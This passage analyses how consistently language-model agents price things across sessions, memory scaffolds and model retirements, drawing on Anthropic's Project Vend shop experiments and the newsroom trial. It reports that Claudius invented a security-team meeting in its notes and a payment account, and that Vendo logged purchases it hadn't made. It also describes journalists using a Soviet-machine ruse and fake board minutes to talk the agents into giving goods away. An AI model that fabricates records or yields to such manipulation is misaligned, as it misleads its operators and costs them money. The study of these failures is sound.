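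With fixed weights, anyone who can reproduce the shop's set-up can run Wednesday's session on Monday. They can type in an invented recall and see what the assistant will charge if a real one comes. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) credits van Fraassen with the point that a person can avoid a Dutch strategy by not announcing how they will update. A set of weights on public sale doesn't have that protection, provided that it gives the same answers on both days.

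*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) turns Lewis's Dutch strategy into such a measure. It compares the prices, before the news, of a contract and of a second contract that pays whatever the first will be worth afterwards. If *D* is the largest gap between two such prices, the most a trader can take is a fraction *D*/(1 + *D*) of the agent's starting wealth. In the kettle shop, assuming that the assistant's price after "no recall" is in order, the gap is $10 on a $100 ticket, so *D* is 0.1 and the trader can take one eleventh of the shop's funds, or about 9%.

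Most published experiments on language models are similar to this test but not the same. Paleka and colleagues check whether the probability a model gives an event equals the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a similar identity. But asking a model to suppose there is a recall is different from telling it there has been one, and Paleka and colleagues call their own checks "static".

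*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how far a model's odds move after evidence with how far its own probabilities imply they should. Larger models scored higher. But the score is a correlation, so a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would get a perfect score, even though a trader could profit by betting against it. According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing models' revised probabilities over four hypotheses with those implied by the models' earlier answers.

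Filbry and colleagues' own version uses the game of twenty questions, in which a model narrows down a list of animals. They compared the model's probabilities with those implied by its separate judgments about each animal. Without step-by-step reasoning, models drifted far from the implied probabilities after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. None of these experiments measured what a customer would win by taking a conditional price in one session and trading against it in another. But the results make it likely that such a customer would profit against some models, and that the profit would depend heavily on how long the model reasons before quoting a price.

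### What the weights cause and what they lack

The best reason to hold the weights to a standard of consistency is that they produce the mismatch and no single session does. The session that priced the wide range at 0.8167 did not contradict anything else in that session, and another session in its place would very likely have given the same number. Changing the weights changes the answer in every session.

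Training can remove some of the mismatch. Dragonevskiy penalised a small model during training for every sure profit a trader could have made from it. Over ten runs, the average profit from asking in two formats was 0.041, against 0.116 for a model trained only to get facts right, and accuracy didn't suffer. An earlier attempt combined the penalty with training on known facts but didn't score the prices the trader bet on against the truth where it was known. Half of its runs produced models that answered 50% to everything or gave confident, consistent answers that had little to do with the truth.

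Repairs from outside the weights have done less well. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks the underlying model related questions before answering, then adjusts its answer to fit the replies. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. Their example shows why adjusting each answer separately has limits. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. A session that starts from the first question averages it with the second and answers about 0.55. A session that starts from the second averages it with the third and answers about 0.65, so the two answers still differ by 0.1.

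A model's weights alone don't determine the probabilities it gives. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, Gemma 4 had to judge which of four invented proteins had produced a measurement. It gave the likeliest protein a probability of 0.643 with reasoning switched off and 0.967, the correct answer, with reasoning on. The weights and the evidence were the same both times, so the probability depended on how the deployer had set up the model.

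The weights also fail the tests that the political party passed, because they keep no record of a sale from one session to the next. A commitment can be lost even within a conversation if it never reaches the transcript. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* had models secretly choose an answer to a riddle and reply "yes" or "no" to guesses. Their chosen answers tended to change from turn to turn.

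One could still demand agreement between sessions without treating the weights as an agent. All 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's sessions had the same evidence about the stock. Hedden holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of belief. If so, every session should have reached the same probabilities, and inconsistent prices prove that at least one session got them wrong. But this demand applies equally to a session running on a rival company's model, so it gives no special reason to require agreement between sessions that share weights.

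No one can expect a set of weights to be completely consistent across every question it might receive. Checking whether a large set of prices is fully coherent belongs to a class of problems called NP-complete, for which no known method stays fast as the set grows. Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited reasoner, human or machine, can be coherent only up to a point. Someone has to choose the questions on which consistency matters, and the obvious way is to look for prices that affect spending from the same pool of money.

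The three prices from the worked example show how much this choice matters. Suppose two brokers run their trading desks on the same weights and will buy or sell $100 tickets at those prices. A trader buys from the first broker tickets on the two narrow ranges for a total of $78.33, and sells the second broker a ticket on the wide range for $81.67.

| | *z* between −1 and 1 | *z* outside that range |
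|---|---|---|
| First broker | −$21.67 | +$78.33 |
| Second broker | +$18.33 | −$81.67 |
| Both together | −$3.34 | −$3.34 |

The trader makes $3.34 for certain, but neither broker faces a sure loss. Each has taken an ordinary gamble at a price that is fair by its own model's estimate, as Christensen and his wife would have done if they had banked separately. If the trader had made all three trades with one broker, that broker would have lost $3.34 whatever the stock did. Each broker therefore has good reason to make its own sessions agree, and much less reason to pay to make them agree with its competitor's.

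## A shop run by a model with memory and tools

The two brokers had separate funds, but a small shop uses one fund for all its purchases and sales. In spring 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to set up such a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and let its model Claude run it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase.

### A fridge, a till and some notes

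The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran it with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed the agent Claudius. According to its system prompt, Claudius owned the business, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could also search the web and write emails to suppliers, but the emails did not reach real suppliers. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

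Claudius also had tools for writing notes and reading them later, which it used to track information such as the shop's balance and expected cash flow. It needed them because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Once the early messages no longer fit, only the notes and the prompt connect Claudius this week with Claudius last week, although Anthropic describes it as one long-running instance of the model. The candidate for the part that should be consistent is therefore the model together with its scaffold.

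The shop lost money. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over time but did not give a total for the loss. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a fashion for metal cubes. The steepest fall in net value came when Claudius bought a large number of them and priced them below what it had paid.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with consistency. Claudius missed a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. It replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

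Anthropic doesn't say who supplied the opening balance. The prompt called Claudius the owner, but Claudius had no money of its own, so the loss presumably fell on Anthropic, Andon Labs or both. Anthropic's employees got the cheap cubes, so if Anthropic funded the shop, part of its loss benefited its own staff.

### The discount that came back

People talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One employee questioned this discount, since employees made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

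Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and Claudius lists it at $12. With 25% off, an employee pays $9, and the shop loses $1 on the sale. If 99 customers in 100 qualify for the discount, the shop takes in an average of $9.03 per item, still below cost. Claudius could have offered the same discount without a loss by listing the item at $16. Employees would then have paid $12, and the shop would have kept its $2 margin.

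This is closer to a sure loss than the cheap cubes were. Claudius took orders in advance for special items, so an employee who knew the cost and the discount could have worked out the shop's loss before ordering, and then ordered again. It still isn't a Dutch book in the strict sense, because the $10 is a supplier's price and not Claudius's own estimate of the item's value. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius planned to sell one product at a loss to attract people who would buy others, as a shopkeeper might.

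A shopkeeper can have good reasons to restore a discount days after ending it, but Anthropic reports none in this case. Perhaps Claudius never adopted a policy and just agreed with the employee who wanted the discounts to end, then with the employees who wanted a discount. Anthropic similarly suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, the tendency to please in the model's weights stayed the same all week, and the shop's announcements conflicted because employees wanted opposite things.

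### How a decision reaches the next customer

For Monday's decision to affect a sale on Thursday, four things have to happen:

1. The agent stores the decision by writing it in its notes.
2. When a customer asks for a discount, the agent or its software searches the notes and retrieves the decision.
3. The software places the decision in the model's context.
4. The model acts on the decision by refusing the discount, and the checkout charges the full price.

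The agent may fail at the first step by writing nothing or writing something false. Around 1 April, Claudius insisted for a time that it was a real person and would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place, so even perfect retrieval would have returned a false record.

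A newer agent had a similar problem with ordinary orders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo recorded some purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies arrived just in time.

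Retrieval can fail because many systems search for notes that resemble the current message. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, by Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett, gives the example of a question about investments that doesn't retrieve the agent's safety rules. Similarly, if a customer asks, "Could you do anything on this cube?", the search may miss a note headed "simplified pricing" because the two have little wording in common.

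Even when the software finds a note, the note must share limited space with stock lists, supplier emails and the customer's own messages. Older notes, such as a list of last week's valid codes, may contradict it. How well a model uses a fact in a long text also depends on where the fact appears.

At the last step, the model may read the decision and still make an exception to it. Or it may say it is following the decision while the software does something else. Perrier and Bennett imagine an agent that assures a user it never stores personal data while its memory module saves every conversation to disk. Similarly, a model running a shop could announce that it no longer takes discount codes while the checkout still accepts them.

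Anthropic doesn't identify which step failed when the staff discount came back. It names learning and memory as substantial challenges in the first phase, which suggests that one of the earlier steps failed, but its suspicion about the model's helpfulness points to the last step. The right fix depends on which it was, because better notes won't help a model that reads its own policy and then makes an exception for anyone who asks politely.

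### One note and twenty requests

Suppose retrieval is the only step that can fail, and it works 95% of the time. The chance that the shop refuses the discount in all 20 independent requests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one customer gets it. For a 95% chance of refusing all 20, retrieval would have to work about 99.7% of the time.

If each lapse affects only one sale, the shop wrongly grants an average of one discount per 20 requests and loses $1 on the item from the earlier example. But a lapse can produce a discount code, and Claudius let other people benefit from codes. Suppose that after the first lapse the shop honours the code for everyone who asks. The customer in position *k* then pays full price only if retrieval has worked all *k* times, so the probability of a discounted sale is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Over 20 customers, this gives an average of 7.8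 discounted sales and raises the expected loss from $1 to about $7.80.

Real requests aren't independent either. If one way of asking fails to bring up the note, it will probably fail again, and a customer who finds it can reuse it or tell a colleague. When failures cluster like this, the decision holds for all 20 requests more than 36% of the time, but once it fails, it tends to keep failing.

### Stored somewhere, absent when it matters

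Perrier and Bennett's distinction between stored information and information present at the moment of decision is stricter when a decision depends on several facts at once. To refuse a bad discount for the right reason, a shopkeeper might need to know both that the item cost $10 and that the shop has ended discounts. Suppose the agent's day goes like this:

| Time | Cost in context? | Decision in context? | What the agent does |
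|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Yes | No | Reads the supplier's quote and lists the item at $12 |
| 11:00 | No | Yes | Reads its pricing notes and tells a colleague that discounts have ended |
| 14:00 | No | No | Answers an employee and offers 25% off |

Each fact was in the context at some point during the day, which Perrier and Bennett call occurrence. The two facts were never in the context at the same time, so there was no co-instantiation, as they call it. An evaluator who asked about the cost at 9:00 and the policy at 11:00 would have received two correct answers.

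The paper turns this into two scores. An agent's weak persistence is the share of periods in which each required fact is present at some step, and its strong persistence is the share in which all the facts are present at the same step. An agent that repeated this day all year would score 1 on the weak measure and 0 on the strong one. The paper leaves measuring these scores on real systems to future work.

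Even the strong score can be too generous. It requires the facts to be together only once in each period, so an agent that read both at 9:00 and forgot them by 14:00 would get full marks for the day. An evaluator can avoid this by shortening the period to the single step at which the agent answers the customer. A perfect score would still not show whether the model acted on what it read.

Older designs for artificial agents kept beliefs and goals in permanent stores that the program read together whenever it acted. A shop can do the same for its prices. If the checkout blocks any sale below the recorded cost, it will block the $9 sale whatever is in the model's context, but it will also stop the agent from clearing old stock below cost.

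### Procedures, a manager and newer models

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the second phase. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and revised the instructions. It also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.

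New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before giving a quote. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and compares such procedures to institutional memory. A procedure in the system prompt also doesn't depend on retrieval, because the model reads it every time.

Anthropic was less successful with a second agent, Seymour Cash, which it installed as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. In one message, Seymour banned prices with margins below 50%. After it was installed, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits.

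On the item that costs the shop $10, a discounted sale loses $1. If the customer gets a full refund and keeps the item, the shop loses $10, as much as on ten discounted sales. Anyone who counted only discounts would have missed this loss and thought the shop was keeping its resolution. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the same blind spots. A third agent, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better, partly because it had a clearly separate job.

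As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive. It is hard to know how much the better records contributed, because the model, tools and prompts all changed during the phase, and the employees who bought from the shop grew tired of pressing for deals. Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had yet made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. Anthropic again doesn't say which company's money was at risk in the second phase.

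### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic offered a similar machine to reporters who were eager to break it. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes the trial in the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The agent, again called Claudius, started with a balance of $1,000. At first it ran on Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases.

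Claudius began strictly, telling the staff, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions." Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced two hours of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

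After a week Anthropic switched to a second version, which used Sonnet 4.5, included Seymour Cash, and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine posted fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fake, and Seymour told it to accept nothing until a board member confirmed them. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

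Poor storage probably doesn't explain this, since the agents had written down both the suspicion and the demand for confirmation in the same private chat. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up, which would put the fault at the third step. The agents may instead have had the warning in context and given in anyway. Stern's account isn't enough to tell which happened, because nobody published what each agent had in its context when Seymour gave way.

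The loss is weak evidence of what an ordinary shop would lose, because the customers were trying to cause trouble and the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to the public. Stern doesn't say who supplied the $1,000. The journalists got the free goods. A human could have stopped the PlayStation order by not approving it, at least in the first week.

### A shop with its own lease

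In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Because the money came from Andon Labs, the company pays if Luna buys badly. The stock was odd at first. A visitor that month found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

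Luna also hired people. Lichtenberg reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so Luna's mistakes shouldn't cost them their wages. When one worker performed poorly, Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This fits Perrier and Bennett's distinction well, because the rules existed all along but seem to have affected the decision only when somebody brought them up.

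By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was claiming that humans probably couldn't run the office vending machine much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he said it at the conference for which Vendo had misplaced the orders. He also conceded that the agents handle a single task well but become overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

An agent may also break a promise for reasons unrelated to memory. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, in which machines compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This may have been a lapse or a way to win customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a related single-agent test whose headline score is the money left after a simulated year, so breaking a promise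 would raise the score if doing so was profitable. The price agreement is also a poor example of a commitment that should have lasted, because a shop ought not to keep a promise to fix prices.

### When Claudius is still Claudius

The first Claudius passed two of the three tests drawn from the political party. It kept a record, and people acted on its decisions, since Andon Labs stocked what it ordered and customers paid the prices it set. But it did not reliably use the record when making new decisions. The later version did better because the scaffold showed the model costs and procedures without the model having to look them up.

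There is a strong case for expecting Claudius to be consistent, because it had one balance, one stated purpose, and notes that could carry information from one day to the next. Anthropic and Andon Labs designed the notes and the checkout, so they were in the best position to make it consistent.

But by December the shopkeeper had a newer model, new instructions and new records, and only its name and job had clearly stayed the same since April. Anthropic notes that there was no completely clean break between the two phases.

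Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, offer a way to measure such changes. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a chosen tolerance over a chosen period. They then propose five measures:

- *Identifiability*: whether repeated starts from the same prompt produce the same self-description.
- *Continuity*: whether the agent recalls facts from earlier in a session, such as an ID number it was given.
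- *Consistency*: whether it gives equivalent answers to differently worded versions of a question.
- *Persistence*: whether its account of itself and its goals stays similar from one session to the next.
- *Recovery*: how far corrective prompts bring it back after something has disturbed it.

In the first experiments, simulated agents talked with a second model, and the agents' self-descriptions became less similar to the original prompt as the conversations went on.

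These measures are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a shop will keep its word. Claudius could have passed a test of continuity by recalling its decision to end discounts, even while granting another discount. The persistence score also doesn't show how much an agent has changed overall, because it divides the difference between each session and the next by the largest difference between any two sessions. A smaller result gives a higher score. If an agent's self-description moves in the same direction by equal steps over 11 sessions, each step is a tenth of the largest difference, and the agent scores about 0.9 despite never returning to where it began. If there are only two sessions and they differ slightly, that difference is also the largest, so the score is close to 0.

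Perrier and Bennett accept that no single definition of agency suits every purpose, so someone has to choose which attributes matter. For a shop, the obvious ones are its unfilled orders, the prices it has quoted, the refunds it owes and the money available to pay them. A new model that reads the old notes can take all of these on, and so can a model given a new prompt. If Anthropic had told Claudius to clear its shelves by Friday instead of maximising profit, an employee who had already paid for a tungsten cube could still have expected to receive it.

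Deleting the notes would do more damage, even with the same model and prompt. The agent would still call itself Claudius and describe its job correctly, so a test based on self-description might miss the change. But the agent would have no record that anyone had paid for a cube. A customer would care much more about this than about a switch from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5.

Copying the notes creates a different problem. Suppose two of the shop's machines start with identical notes, including one that the shop owes a customer $50, and keep separate notes from then on. The customer gets the refund from the first machine, then gets it again from the second, which has no record of the first payment. Both machines correctly followed their record of the same promise, but the shop has paid $100 instead of $50.

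## A model replaced by its successor while its contracts run

Claudius kept its name while Anthropic moved it from one model to the next. Most businesses that rely on a language model will have to make a similar change, because developers withdraw old versions, and some of the old version's promises will still be outstanding when that happens. If the lineage (the succession of versions in one role) is what should be consistent, the new version's prices should fit with those of the version it replaced.

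### Sixty-one days' notice

On 5 June 2026, Anthropic told developers using Claude Opus 4.1 that it would retire the model on 5 August and recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models, and these developers got 61. They couldn't keep using Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's own service after that, because requests to retired models fail there. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude, set their own retirement dates.

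Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's identifier. A shop that had used it to sell two-year warranties would have had to hand those warranties to a successor model. Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each of its current models, and in October 2026 the latest of these dates was 7 October 2027.

Anthropic leaves customers to test how a new model behaves on their own tasks. One difference that matters directly for prices is control over temperature, a setting that determines how random the output is. Developers could adjust it in Opus 4.1, and a shop might have turned it down so that similar customers got similar quotes. Opus 4.8 returns an error if a developer changes the temperature from its default, and Anthropic suggests steering the model through the prompt instead.

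Notice periods vary. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models offered through its API (the interface for other companies' software), three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date. Users of the ChatGPT app got less warning about GPT-4o. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove the model from the app on 13 February, 15 days later. Developers kept their access for the time being, and business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April.

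### A contract sold for $25 and bought back for $50

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant trades contracts that pay $100 if the maker announces a recall before the end of the year. In July the old version assigns a recall a probability of 25% and sells a customer one contract for $25. In August the shop switches to the new version. Nothing has happened to make a recall more likely, but the new version assigns it a probability of 50% and buys the contract back for $50.

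| | Recall | No recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old version sells the contract | +$25 | +$25 |
| New version buys it back | −$50 | −$50 |
| Payment on the contract | none | none |
| Shop's total | −$25 | −$25 |

The customer can plan this only if they know in July that the price will rise. If it were going to fall to $10, buying at $25 would lose $15, and the customer would profit instead by selling the shop a contract for $25 and buying it back for $10. The customer needs to know only the direction of the change to choose the trade, though its size determines the profit.

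The direction is often easy to find out. The replacement is usually on sale before the old version disappears, and the retirement notice gives its name and the deadline for switching. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results. A trader who can imitate the shop's set-up can do the same with only an account with the developer, whereas the prescient bookie had to foresee the storm clouds.

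A trader who knew how a new version's prices generally differed from the old one's might not need to test each contract. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared several models' probabilities with market prices and found that most models tended to stay away from probabilities near 0% or 100%, some much more than others. It compared different models, not versions of one model. But if a new version were known to have this tendency more strongly than the old one, its low prices would tend to be higher and its high prices lower, so a trader could buy the cheap contracts and sell the expensive ones before the switch.

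### News and retraining

The shop would also lose $25 if the price had risen because of news. Suppose a safety report is due in August, and in July the assistant thinks a bad report and a clean one are equally likely. A bad report would raise its probability of a recall to 50%, and a clean one would lower it to zero. Its July price is the average of the two resulting prices, 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $0 = $25. A customer who buys in July gains $25 after a bad report and loses $25 after a clean one, so the customer cannot count on a profit in advance.

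With retraining, the new version will output 50% whatever the maker does in August. The old price is therefore not an average of the possible new prices, so the customer's gain has no matching risk.

Real updates mix the two, because a newer model has usually learned from more recent text. A shop can partly separate them by putting the same recent reports about the kettles into both versions' contexts. If the prices then agree, the earlier difference probably came from the new version knowing more. If they still differ, retraining is a more likely cause, though the new version may know something the reports left out.

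### How far versions differ

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early measurement of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 became much better at it. On questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

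Later studies find the same unevenness. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old version answered correctly and its successor got wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale, which was marked correct, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On one small programming test, after each of five updates, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. The models were small and open, and none reasoned at length before answering.

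The deployer's instructions also affect how much an update changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) swapped newer models from six families into systems that judge search results, without changing the prompts. In nearly every family, more of the old version's correct judgments were lost with a detailed rubric prompt than with a simpler one. A shop with long instructions about pricing may therefore have more to check after an update.

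*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares the probabilities that successive Claude versions gave for events on the prediction market Polymarket, without access to news. On about 1,500 questions that the market settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 and Opus 4.6 had 0.192, where lower is better. The newer version seems to have been slightly worse, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the difference (0.001 to 0.017) only just excludes zero and this was one of five comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 did not differ significantly.

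Scores like these can also fail to show the gap that a trader exploits. If recalls of this kind happen 37.5% of the time, the old version's 25% and the new version's 50% are equally far from the true rate, so the two versions have the same expected Brier score. A shop that compared only their scores would see no difference and still lose $25 on every contract.

### When a version should defer to its successor

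If the lineage is what should be consistent over time, Reflection applies across versions. The old version's probability for E, conditional on its successor assigning E 50%, should be 50%. If the old version were also certain that its successor would assign 50%, it would charge $50 in July, and the customer would gain nothing.

If the old version doesn't defer to its successor, a trader may not need to know which way the price will move. Suppose the old version assigns a 60% chance to its successor putting E at 50%, but its own probability for E, if that happens, is still 25%. The bets that guaranteed a loss for Christensen's couple then also work against the two versions, and cost the shop 0.25 × 0.6 × $100 = $15. A real shop is very unlikely to take bets on its next software update, so a trader is more likely to test both versions.

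Whether the old version should defer to its successor depends on the kind of change coming. Delia had no reason to adopt the confidence in kebabs that she expected to feel when drunk, and *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) makes the same point about someone who becomes sure, after ten drinks, that she can drive safely. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) proposes a narrower principle, under which an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Retraining doesn't meet that condition, because developers adjust a model's weights to make it more useful, safer or cheaper to run, and nothing in this process ensures that its estimates about recalls will change only in response to evidence about recalls.

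The old version can still have good reason to defer to its successor in a particular case, for example if the successor has read the maker's latest safety filings or has done better on past recalls. It has good reason not to defer if the successor is likely to be worse on the question. In Li and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 on geopolitical questions, scoring 0.229 against 0.102. There were only 34 of these questions, so this is a hint at most, but someone pricing a contract on a ceasefire shouldn't assume that the newer model will forecast better.

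If the successor is worse, perhaps it should be guided by its predecessor. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is forward-looking and suits learning. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. In the shop's case, the new version would take the old 25% as its guide, provided that the shop puts that figure in the new version's context and has grounds to think the change was for the worse.

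The shop can look for such grounds by giving both versions the same few hundred questions with known answers while both are still available. A person can't test her future self this way before deciding whether to trust her. The questions should be about events too recent to be in either model's training data, or the test will measure recall.

### Pricing through an update

The shop could keep using the old version for E until the contract ends, but it would then have to price every contract on E with that version, including new ones. Otherwise the customer could keep the July contract and sell the shop an identical new one at the new version's price of $50. If there were a recall, the shop would pay $100 on the July contract and collect $100 on the new one. If there weren't, neither contract would pay anything. The shop would lose $25 overall in both cases.

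This remedy works only while the version remains available. If the developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring a version, a shop can be sure of keeping it only for contracts of up to 60 days, unless the developer has promised a later date. The shop could keep its own copy of an open model's weights, but it would have to run the model itself. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A shop that sells one-year contracts and uses each new version for new contracts has the same problem on a smaller scale. It also has to accept the old version's mistakes for as long as it keeps that version.

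A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That name was meant to follow the version in the ChatGPT app, so a careful company would avoid it. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found drift in a version that was supposed to stay fixed. One component of its bias towards "yes" or "no" halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The cause is unknown, and the developer seems to have given no notice.

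Alternatively, before each update, the shop's staff could list every contract that will outlast the old version, price it with both versions, and settle on one price wherever the two prices differ. Checking only a sample is risky, because Sheng and Lu found no single warning sign that reliably predicts where a new version will go wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar check of each update against fixed requirements. In a small manual trial with several Claude versions, the check caught one that wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, a fault that an average score could hide.

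A review has to allow for noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing a model with itself, and cites repeat tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The shop should also test the settings it will use. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on partly harmful medical advice and found that its answers to unrelated questions barely changed when it reasoned first, but shifted steadily when he switched reasoning off. If price shifts behave the same way, a shop could test with reasoning on, then turn it off to save money and get a price shift that its review had missed.

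When the review finds the gap in the recall contract, the shop still has to decide which version to believe. If it refuses to buy the contract back, it keeps the $25 if there is no recall and is $75 down if there is one. These outcomes average zero at the old version's 25% chance of a recall, so refusing saves the shop the $25 it would lose by buying back. They average a $25 loss at the new version's 50%, so refusing saves nothing. If the new version is right, the mistake was selling the contract for $25. The shop therefore does better to start the review as soon as it hears of the retirement and to stop selling contracts that will outlast the old version until the review is finished, though it loses some honest sales this way.

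A third remedy is a wider price margin. If the assistant always sells for *m* dollars more than its estimate and buys for *m* dollars less, the customer's profit falls from 25 dollars to 25 − 2*m* dollars.

| Margin | Old version sells at | New version buys at | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| $5 | $30.00 | $45.00 | $15.00 |
| $12.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $0 |

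The margin must be at least half the largest change the shop expects. It requires no records and works even against unannounced changes, but all customers pay for it. At $12.50, an honest buyer pays 50% more than the old version's estimate of the contract's value, and many would go elsewhere.

A review, with a small margin to absorb minor changes, is probably the cheapest of these options for a shop with a few dozen open contracts. A firm with a million contracts would have to automate the review and might also need a larger margin.

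### What passes from one version to the next

The case for treating a lineage as one bearer could rest on its name, character, records or obligations. The name is the weakest basis, because a developer can attach it to a different model overnight. Versions also don't always form a single line. OpenAI recommends the same replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both. If a shop had sold contracts through GPT-4o and bought them through GPT-4.1, the successor would inherit two sets of prices that might already conflict.

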